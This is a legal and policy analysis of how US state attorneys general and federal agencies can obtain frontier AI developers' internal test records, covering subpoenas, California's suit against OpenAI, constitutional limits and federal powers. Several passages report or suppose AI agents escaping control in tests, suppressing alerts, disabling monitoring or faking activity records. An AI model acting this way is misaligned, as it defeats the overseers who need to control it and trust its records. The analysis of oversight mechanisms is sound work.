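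Requests this broad are partly a starting point for negotiation. A request for all documents about a frontier model could cover millions of files, including its source code and weights, and a court might well narrow it. Alabama would also have to connect the material to a possible violation of its consumer law. Gold reports in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* that the state was investigating both whether OpenAI had violated that law and whether its practices put Alabamians at risk. Risk alone might not be enough, because the law covers deceptive and unconscionable business practices. Alabama had not announced a result by early December 2026.

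### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California served its own subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026, as part of an investigation that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced earlier that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wanted more details about the models' security and the risks they posed.

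Bonta sued 47 days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of autonomous agents in tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

So California learned of at least 53 incidents unknown to the public. OpenAI may have volunteered some of this information, because the investigation began weeks before the subpoena. Even so, the case is the best evidence so far that a state can find out about a developer's internal testing without an AI statute. The state's emergency office, OES, had concluded in August that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face break-in.

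The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately tested and trained its models without safeguards that it included in the released versions.

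OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher, because California courts can count violations by the number of people a deceptive statement reached, and millions of Californians use ChatGPT.

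### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had already obtained information and safety commitments from OpenAI through charity and corporate law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Attorneys general supervise charities and protect the assets charities hold for a public purpose, so both states could review OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company.

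The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked OpenAI how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit. He could ask this without suspecting that OpenAI had deceived anyone. During the review, the California and Delaware attorneys general also raised reports of harm to children, according to Feedbagel's *California and Delaware Attorneys General Investigate OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had a strong incentive to answer because either state could have sued to block the restructuring.

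Both states conditionally allowed it to go ahead in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company. A safety committee of the foundation's board reviews OpenAI's models and can stop a release. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

A state can't learn how a model behaves in tests from notice of a change in governance, but the committee's work produces documents, such as minutes, briefings and instructions to the company. Because the committee's reviews are a condition of California's binding agreement with OpenAI, Bonta could ask what it had reviewed and decided. If it must also review models that only OpenAI's staff use, he could ask about those too. In September 2026, Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", in remarks that Shopifreaks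 took from Politico. That suggests the agreement, or at least the relationship behind it, gave him early contact with the company.

Charity law might go further, because California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. The OpenAI Foundation's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and he could argue that a dangerous model bears on that purpose whether or not OpenAI sells it. OpenAI might reply that supervising a charity does not cover the everyday research of a company the charity controls. The argument applies only to OpenAI, because no charity controls Anthropic, Google or Meta.

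### False statements about internal safeguards

For most developers, an attorney general would have to rely on consumer law, which depends on what the company has told the public. A false claim about how a company controls its internal models can be deceptive even if no customer uses those models. California's suit relies partly on this theory, which no court has yet tested against a frontier developer.

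The wording of the claim matters. A court would probably treat a developer's statement that it "takes monitoring seriously" as puffery, a boast too vague to prove false. But if the developer writes that no model can switch off its monitoring, the memo on the four failed trials contradicts that claim. The attorney general could then justify asking for the memo, the trial records and any messages showing what executives knew when they approved the statement.

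In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites the report in his complaint. Any earlier assurance from OpenAI that its monitoring was reliable now seems a reasonable subject for a subpoena. But OpenAI volunteered the report, and other developers may publish less if they see it sued over its own disclosures.

A state also needs a connection to its own residents or market. This is easy to show when a company sells subscriptions there and advertises them as safe, but harder when the claim appears only in a technical paper. A developer could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how the company tests a different model in its laboratory. New York's section 349 is open to this objection because it covers only conduct aimed at consumers. Section 63(12) has no such limit.

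Investors may care more about unreleased models than consumers do. OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing shortly before the June subpoena, and Anthropic has filed too. New York's securities fraud law, the Martin Act, lets the attorney general investigate misleading statements to investors and issue subpoenas. If a prospectus described a company's internal controls as effective, she could ask for the documents behind that claim. The Martin Act may suit a company whose value depends largely on its next model better than consumer law does.

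### SB 53 and the RAISE Act as grounds for a subpoena

The two AI statutes contain no subpoena powers, but an attorney general can use existing powers to investigate suspected breaches of the duties the statutes impose. The attorney general doesn't need to suspect that a consumer was deceived, because the breach is itself a violation.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53, so compliance with it is a matter within his department's jurisdiction under section 11180. Suppose a large developer's safety framework promises to suspend any model that disables its monitoring, and an employee reports that engineers kept using a model after it had done so four times. The attorney general can investigate a breach of the framework and subpoena any internal memo about the failures. He could also demand the full assessment behind a confidential summary to check whether the summary was misleading.

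SB 53 also gives the attorney general more public claims to check, because it requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use, which they might otherwise describe vaguely or not at all.

The attorney general still needs a reason to investigate. OES reads the summaries, but SB 53 does not clearly allow it to show them to him. Section 11180.5 of the Government Code might allow it. The version in Justia's *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007) lets any state agency assist an investigation at the attorney general's request if the matter is reasonably related to the agency's own work. OES could argue that this covers sharing a summary it found suspicious. A developer would reply that SB 53's stricter rule on access takes priority because it is newer and more specific.

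The Unfair Competition Law might also fill a gap in SB 53's penalties, which apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would still have broken the law, and the attorney general could call that an unlawful business practice. The developer could argue that the legislature deliberately exempted smaller companies from penalties. A $2,500 penalty would be little deterrent, but the suspected violation could justify a subpoena.

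In New York, the RAISE Act will provide similar grounds from 1 January 2027. Executive Law 63(12) covers illegal acts as well as fraud, so the case against a developer could resemble the one against Shake A Paw, with the RAISE Act in place of the Pet Lemon Law. The illegality must be repeated or persistent. Missing four quarterly summaries in a row would probably qualify, but a single late incident report might not. The attorney general could still argue that she needs documents to find out whether the late report was part of a pattern.

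She should also have better leads than California's attorney general, because DIGIT must consider sending her the reports it receives. If a report described a model that had faked its activity records, she could subpoena the tests the company ran before its staff began using the model. The company could contest the subpoena on constitutional grounds or argue that federal law overrides state law.

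### When there is no false claim or missed filing

A subpoena is much harder to justify if the developer has said little publicly and obeyed the AI statutes. For example, a start-up may use a powerful model only for its own research, be too small to have to file summaries about internal use, and make no promises about monitoring on its website. If no outsider has been harmed, an attorney general who only wanted to know whether the model was dangerous would struggle to name a law that the company might have broken.

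Bonta's suit could change this in California. He argues in part that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is itself a public nuisance, regardless of what the company said. If the courts agree, the attorney general could treat unsafe internal testing as a suspected violation and would not need to find a false statement before asking how a developer contains its models. But his nuisance claim rests on an attack that hit another company's servers, so a judge could accept it and still refuse to extend it to a model that had never left the laboratory.

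New York's attorney general could try a similar argument under section 349, which lawmakers extended in 2025 to unfair and abusive practices. She would have to show that the company's internal testing had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury.

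## Legal limits on state demands for information

A developer can rarely defeat a state attorney general's subpoena outright, but it can often narrow what it has to hand over. It can object under the federal Constitution, the rules on privileged and secret documents, or federal preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

### Relevance and breadth

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court largely disposed of the objection, often raised by companies, that a broad demand for information is a "fishing expedition". The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain practices and later demanded reports on their compliance, without accusing them of a new violation. The Court upheld the demand even assuming, for the sake of argument, that the commission was fishing. It compared the agency to a grand jury, which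 can investigate on suspicion alone.

Under *Morton Salt*, a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The California Supreme Court applied the same test in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). An attorney general who suspects a company of lying about its monitoring can easily show that tests of that monitoring are relevant.

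A developer has a better chance of succeeding if it objects to a demand's breadth. One of the salt companies warned that regulators might require carmakers to include actual cars in their "reports", and the Court replied that the regulators' power would stop well short of that. A demand for a model's weights is fairly similar, because the weights are the product rather than a record about it. The developer could argue that the state can answer its questions from the developer's test results, with far less risk that the weights are stolen.

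The Court also expected companies to ask the agency for reasonable changes before complaining to a judge. A developer should therefore propose a narrower list and bring evidence of what complying with the original would cost, neither of which the salt companies had done.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and police could immediately arrest an owner who refused. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

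State subpoenas generally pass this test, since a company can object in court before a judge punishes it for refusing. The majority in *Patel* suggested subpoenas as a solution and noted that officials can issue them without probable cause to suspect a violation.

*Patel* would matter more if a state wanted to inspect AI laboratories, as the EU can for some AI systems. In the 45 years before that decision, the Court had recognised only four industries with such a long history of close oversight that officials could search without a warrant or prior review: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A state could argue that training frontier models does pose such a risk, but a developer would answer that its industry was almost unregulated until 2025.

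Even in a closely regulated industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit officials' discretion over whom they search and when. A state could avoid disputes over these requirements by requiring inspectors to get a warrant. A judge can issue one without notifying the company, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. A subpoena for an existing memo seldom raises this problem, because the company has already written the memo. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more open to First Amendment challenge because they require developers to write safety frameworks and risk summaries.

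In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, provided they were reasonable and not too burdensome. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied much stricter standards in two cases. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned reports on how social media companies moderate content such as hate speech, and *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned assessments of how online services might harm children. *NetChoice* is the more worrying precedent for SB 53, because the court found that requiring companies to write the assessments probably violated the First Amendment, even though California had promised to keep them confidential.

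California could reply that both laws pressured companies to take positions on lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns whether a model could escape control or help someone build a weapon. The reports it requires seem more like a chemical company's safety report. This argument is persuasive, but no appeals court has considered it in a case about a frontier AI law. If courts struck down the reporting duties, attorneys general could still use consumer protection law to subpoena documents that developers had written for their own purposes.

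### Retaliation

An otherwise valid subpoena can be unlawful if an official issues it to punish speech. In November 2023, the nonprofit Media Matters reported that advertisements on X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had appeared beside antisemitic posts. Four days later, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation and soon demanded records of the group's funding, communications and reporting.

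In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the demand. Paxton's press release had linked the investigation to the article and called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization", and he had urged other states to investigate it. He had not disputed that his motive was retaliation. In a later order, the D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that a court had also blocked a similar demand from Missouri.

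Evidence of harm matters as well as evidence of motive. Media Matters submitted sworn statements that editors had declined to publish two articles and that outside groups had become reluctant to work with it. Twitter had lost a similar case against Paxton in 2022 because its claims of self-censorship were too vague.

A developer might have a good retaliation claim if it campaigned against a state AI bill and the attorney general then attacked its politics when announcing a subpoena. Without such evidence, the state could point to an ordinary reason to investigate, such as a break-in at another company or an employee's complaint.

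### *First Choice* and the route to federal court

Developers may now be able to raise some First Amendment objections to state demands for information before a court orders them to comply. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed the names, addresses and employers of donors to First Choice, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. Lower federal courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered the group to comply. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could sue without waiting for such an order, because the demand could deter donors as soon as it arrived (King & Spalding, *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport*, 2026).

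In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled only on standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether the subpoena at issue violated the First Amendment, and it sent the case back to the appeals court.

King & Spalding expects the decision to give companies more leverage in negotiations over sensitive material. The benefit to frontier developers is probably modest, since records of how a model behaved in a test contain nothing about anyone's donations or beliefs. The decision is more likely to help OpenAI against Alabama's demand that it name every employee who had raised a safety concern. OpenAI could argue that the request would discourage staff from speaking up, though courts developed the right of association mainly to protect political, religious and other advocacy groups.

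### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' communications with company lawyers but not to the underlying facts. A developer can withhold an email asking its lawyers whether a failed test is reportable, but copying a lawyer on the test results does not make the results privileged.

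A related rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A state could make the same argument about a risk assessment that a developer's safety framework already requires. An investigation that lawyers commission after an incident has a better claim to protection, but the state can still question employees about what happened.

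Two other arguments against disclosure usually fail. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Morton Salt*, and most courts do not recognise a general privilege for a company's candid self-criticism.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it. A developer's training methods, test questions and even its models' failures could fit this description. California lets companies withhold trade secrets from evidence unless withholding them would conceal fraud or cause injustice, but judges usually order disclosure and restrict who may read the material.

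State law often restricts how officials handle the information, too. California's subpoena statute generally bars them from disclosing what they learn from a company's private records, except in settings such as court testimony. In Texas, only authorised staff in the attorney general's office may see the documents unless the company consents or a court finds good cause. If a developer fears that rivals will get its secrets, the state's strongest response is to cite these rules and the exemptions in public-records laws.

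The objection is much stronger when a state wants to publish the information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets that it had promised to keep confidential. xAI relied partly on this argument when it sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

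Confidentiality rules don't prevent hacking, and a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring could be dangerous if hackers stole it. A developer could therefore reasonably ask officials to read the most sensitive files on the developer's computers.

### Testing in another state

Courts have inferred limits on state laws from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, and a developer might invoke them if Alabama tried to regulate its laboratory in San Francisco. But effects outside a state are not enough to make its law invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of those pigs elsewhere. A state still may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones.

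The state's courts also need jurisdiction over the company. In 2018, Massachusetts' highest court made Exxon answer a demand about its internal knowledge of climate change, because Exxon-branded stations sold fuel in the state and the investigation concerned what the company had told consumers. By the same reasoning, Alabama could ask what OpenAI knew about its models' safety when it sold ChatGPT subscriptions there. A developer with no customers in Alabama would have a much stronger objection to jurisdiction.

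An attorney general who sends a demand to another state may also have to defend it in court there. The D.C. Circuit let Media Matters sue Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton in Washington partly because he had sent a process server to deliver the demand in the city.

### The executive order and the Colorado case

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" laws and refer them to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order mentions laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, a description that could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

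The order cannot itself displace either statute. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, and does not mention presidential orders. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure with a memorandum, even to carry out an international court's judgment. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a judge must find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A federal agency can override state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that power.

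xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the department's move as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

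A federal victory there would not necessarily endanger California's or New York's reporting duties. The government argues that Colorado's law violates equal protection by pushing companies to treat people differently by race and sex, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain nothing similar. xAI's free-speech claims are more relevant to those duties. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) calls the case an emerging battleground over developers' speech rights. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the task force had sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

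### What Congress might remove

Congress can override state laws, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on some state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", and federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December.

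The House wording would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and an attorney general could then no longer base a subpoena on a suspected breach of the suspended duties. General consumer law would probably survive because it does not target AI.

How much state law a federal statute blocks depends partly on its wording. A federal law on cigarettes barred state requirements "based on smoking and health", but in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008) the Supreme Court let smokers sue under Maine's general ban on deception. Another federal law barred state rules "relating to" airline prices, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Court held that it stopped states from applying consumer law to fare advertisements. If Congress barred every state law relating to AI development, a developer could cite *Morales* to challenge a state subpoena about false safety claims.

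Even under the House wording, Bonta's claim that unsafe testing is a public nuisance would be vulnerable, because OpenAI could argue that he was using a general law to regulate how companies develop models.

Congress could also leave state consumer law in place and remove only attorneys general's power to issue subpoenas under it. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks for breaking state law but could not issue his own investigative subpoenas to them. A similar rule for AI would require attorneys general to file a lawsuit before they could demand a developer's internal tests.

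### A subpoena for an unreleased model's test results

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco tells customers that its models cannot switch off their monitoring. An employee then tells California's attorney general that an unreleased model switched off its monitoring in four of 200 trials. The attorney general subpoenas the full results, the safety staff's memo, every message about the model, and the model's weights.

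| Rank | Objection | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal privilege | The company withholds requests for legal advice and the lawyers' replies, but not the results or the memo |
| 2 | Breadth | The judge limits the messages to certain staff and dates, and probably refuses the demand for weights |
| 3 | Trade secrets | The company produces the results, with limits on who can read them |
| 4 | First Amendment | Fails without evidence that the attorney general is punishing the company's speech |
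| 5 | Testing outside the state | Fails, because the company is based in California |
| 6 | Federal preemption | Fails, because no federal statute displaces the state's consumer law |
| 7 | Fourth Amendment | Fails, because the company can go to court before facing a penalty |

The privilege objection is the strongest but covers the fewest documents. The staff wrote the memo to report a technical problem, so the company would struggle to call it legal advice. The breadth objection could save the company far more work, and the attorney general might agree to a narrower list without a hearing, since he most needs the results and the memo.

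The ranking of the company's objections would change with the facts. If the company had made no public claim about monitoring and had complied with SB 53, its best objection would be that the attorney general had no possible violation to investigate. If Alabama sent the subpoena and the company had no customers there, its best objection would be that the state lacked jurisdiction.

Even unsuccessful objections take time to resolve. If a dispute lasted six months, the company might have replaced the model before the attorney general saw any test results.

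## Federal powers in the United States

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report to the federal government, but three existing statutes let federal officials obtain information from companies in almost any industry. The Defense Production Act of 1950 concerns national defence, the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 concerns competition and consumer protection, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 concerns technology exports. Since June 2026, the White House has asked developers to share their most capable models voluntarily before release.

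### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President use regulations, subpoenas or other means to obtain information from "any person" when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials can require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect records and premises. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

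Officials need a defence purpose, but they do not have to suspect a violation or wait for the company to sell anything. They must first define the scope of the inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York later adopted. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The White House said that by January 2024 the department was using the Act to compel developers to report their safety test results.

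In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify BIS if it was training a model above the general threshold or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. They would have covered:

- the company's current and planned training, and how it protected the process from attack
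- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

Under the proposed rule, a developer that decided in February to start a large training run in June would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, long before anyone could use the model. If the safety staff later found that the model switched off its activity records in four of 200 trials, BIS could have asked for the results, even if the company never meant to release the model. BIS would have written the questions, whereas California, which also gets quarterly filings about internal models, lets the company decide what to put in the summary.

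### What the revocation left in place

President Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The revocation ended the instruction to Commerce to collect the reports, and BIS never finalized its rule. Section 705 survived because a president cannot repeal a statute, so a president could demand similar reports again without asking Congress.

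A developer might challenge such a demand. Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress wrote the Act to help the government secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise the safety of a new technology. BIS answered that the armed forces would come to depend on AI models and needed to know whether these were reliable and secure. That seems a good enough reason for a single study of the industry, but permanent quarterly reports from a handful of companies look more like regulation. No court ruled on the reports before the revocation. The government still surveys manufacturers for defence purposes. In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing (Newsroom America).

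The Act is also due to expire on 11 December 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension moved the expiry date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). A bill in Congress would extend the Act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

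Section 705 expires with most of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). However, the section's text gives the President the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If Congress let the Act lapse, the government could argue that it may keep demanding information until December 2028, but a developer would reply that little of the Act remained to administer.

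### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions about their "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and relations with other companies. The commissioners vote on each set of orders. They do not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law, and they typically use the power to study an industry. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court upheld a demand made under section 6.

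The FTC has used these orders on AI companies at least twice:

| Date | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, including their effect on decisions about new products |
| September 2025 | Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | Chatbots that act as companions, including how companies test for harm to children before and after release |

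Both groups were small, partly because a federal agency needs the White House budget office's approval to put the same questions to ten or more companies. This requirement is hardly an obstacle in frontier AI, which has so few developers.

A company that ignores an order faces a penalty of only about $700 a day, starting after 30 days' notice from the FTC. The government can also ask a court to order an answer, which is a more serious threat because the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The FTC may publish what it learns from the answers, except for trade secrets.

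Section 6(b) does not limit the FTC's questions to products on sale. The FTC could ask all the large developers which models their staff use, how long they keep them internal, and what tests they run first. It would need to link the questions to its work on competition or consumer protection. Competition would be easier, since the head of OpenAI's Codex has described an unreleased model as the company's biggest competitive advantage. An inquiry purely into whether a model might escape human control would fit the FTC's role less well. Section 6(b) also does not entitle the FTC to test a model.

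### Export controls and the letter of 12 June

BIS also administers export controls. It can require a company to get a licence before sending controlled technology abroad or releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). It can subpoena and inspect records to enforce these rules. Export law gives it no general power to ask how safe a model is, but a company that needs a licence has to satisfy the officials who grant it.

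On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The models became available again on 1 July.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. The essay finds the legal basis weak because Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the letter to foreigners of every nationality and named no military use.

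The larger difficulty is that answering a user's question may not count as an export. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This comparison favours Anthropic because it suggests that answers are not exports merely because they can be used to copy a model's abilities. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on 23 June.

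The government's legal position is better for a model that nobody outside the company uses, because engineers handle the weights directly and, according to the essay, giving someone access to weights probably does release technology. BIS could therefore try to require a licence before a developer's foreign staff, other than permanent residents, worked on an internal model, and could ask for the model's test results when the company applied. There is no public sign that it has done this, and in May 2025 it rescinded the January 2025 rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

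### Thirty days' access under the June order

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

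Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. The developer can also help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies taking part could face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-team results.

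Federal testing before release predates this order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed, also voluntarily, to give the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It does not rule out other restrictions on models, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce's letter to Anthropic is therefore consistent with the order, as a new reporting duty under section 705 would be. The order cites no particular statute, only "the Constitution and the laws". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as a continuation of the administration's usual reliance on broad executive discretion.

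The administration finished the framework by early August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the case from the plaintiff's side.

On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged communications within the government. The Information's *Trump Administration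 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The last exemption usually protects drafts and advice, so it is a weak basis for withholding the document if officials are already applying it to companies. The classification claim may be stronger. Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority. Until a court orders their release, the public cannot check what a participating developer must hand over or which law, if any, officials think supports the request.

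### Law and pressure

Anthropic received a formal order in June and would have risked heavy fines and possibly prosecution by defying it, while OpenAI received only a request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. No statute is known to have required this limit.

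Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of what its author predicted when Trump signed the order. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government was now choosing which organisations could use the newest models.

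A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) also treats the order as voluntary, but considers this a fault. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, she argues that the order created the framework for a workable system of regulation, including a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, but failed to make that system mandatory.

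A developer that declined to take part would break no known rule, so she is right about the law. But a developer that has watched Commerce remove a competitor's best models from the market is unlikely to decline, and that pressure is most of what Conner means by licensing. In practice, the arrangement differs from a real licence because officials have published no criteria and a company has no formal decision to appeal.

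The difference matters more for information-gathering, because a company that answers voluntarily can decline a question or leave out a document, and officials have no right to what it withholds. It must not lie, because wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. The pressure also depends on the company wanting to sell something, so a developer that planned no release would have much less reason to cooperate.

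### Models with no planned release

| Power | What triggers it | Is an answer compulsory? | Does it cover a model with no planned release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 | A defence purpose, plus an order or rule from the executive branch | Yes | Yes, but no demand for reports on frontier models is now in force |
| Section 6(b) | A vote by the FTC | Yes | Yes, for written answers and reports |
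| Export controls | An export, or release of technology to a foreign national | Yes, within an investigation or licence application | Only if the weights go abroad or foreign staff can use them |
| June 2026 framework | The developer's choice to take part | No | It can ask for a ruling on a model under development, but the access period assumes a release |

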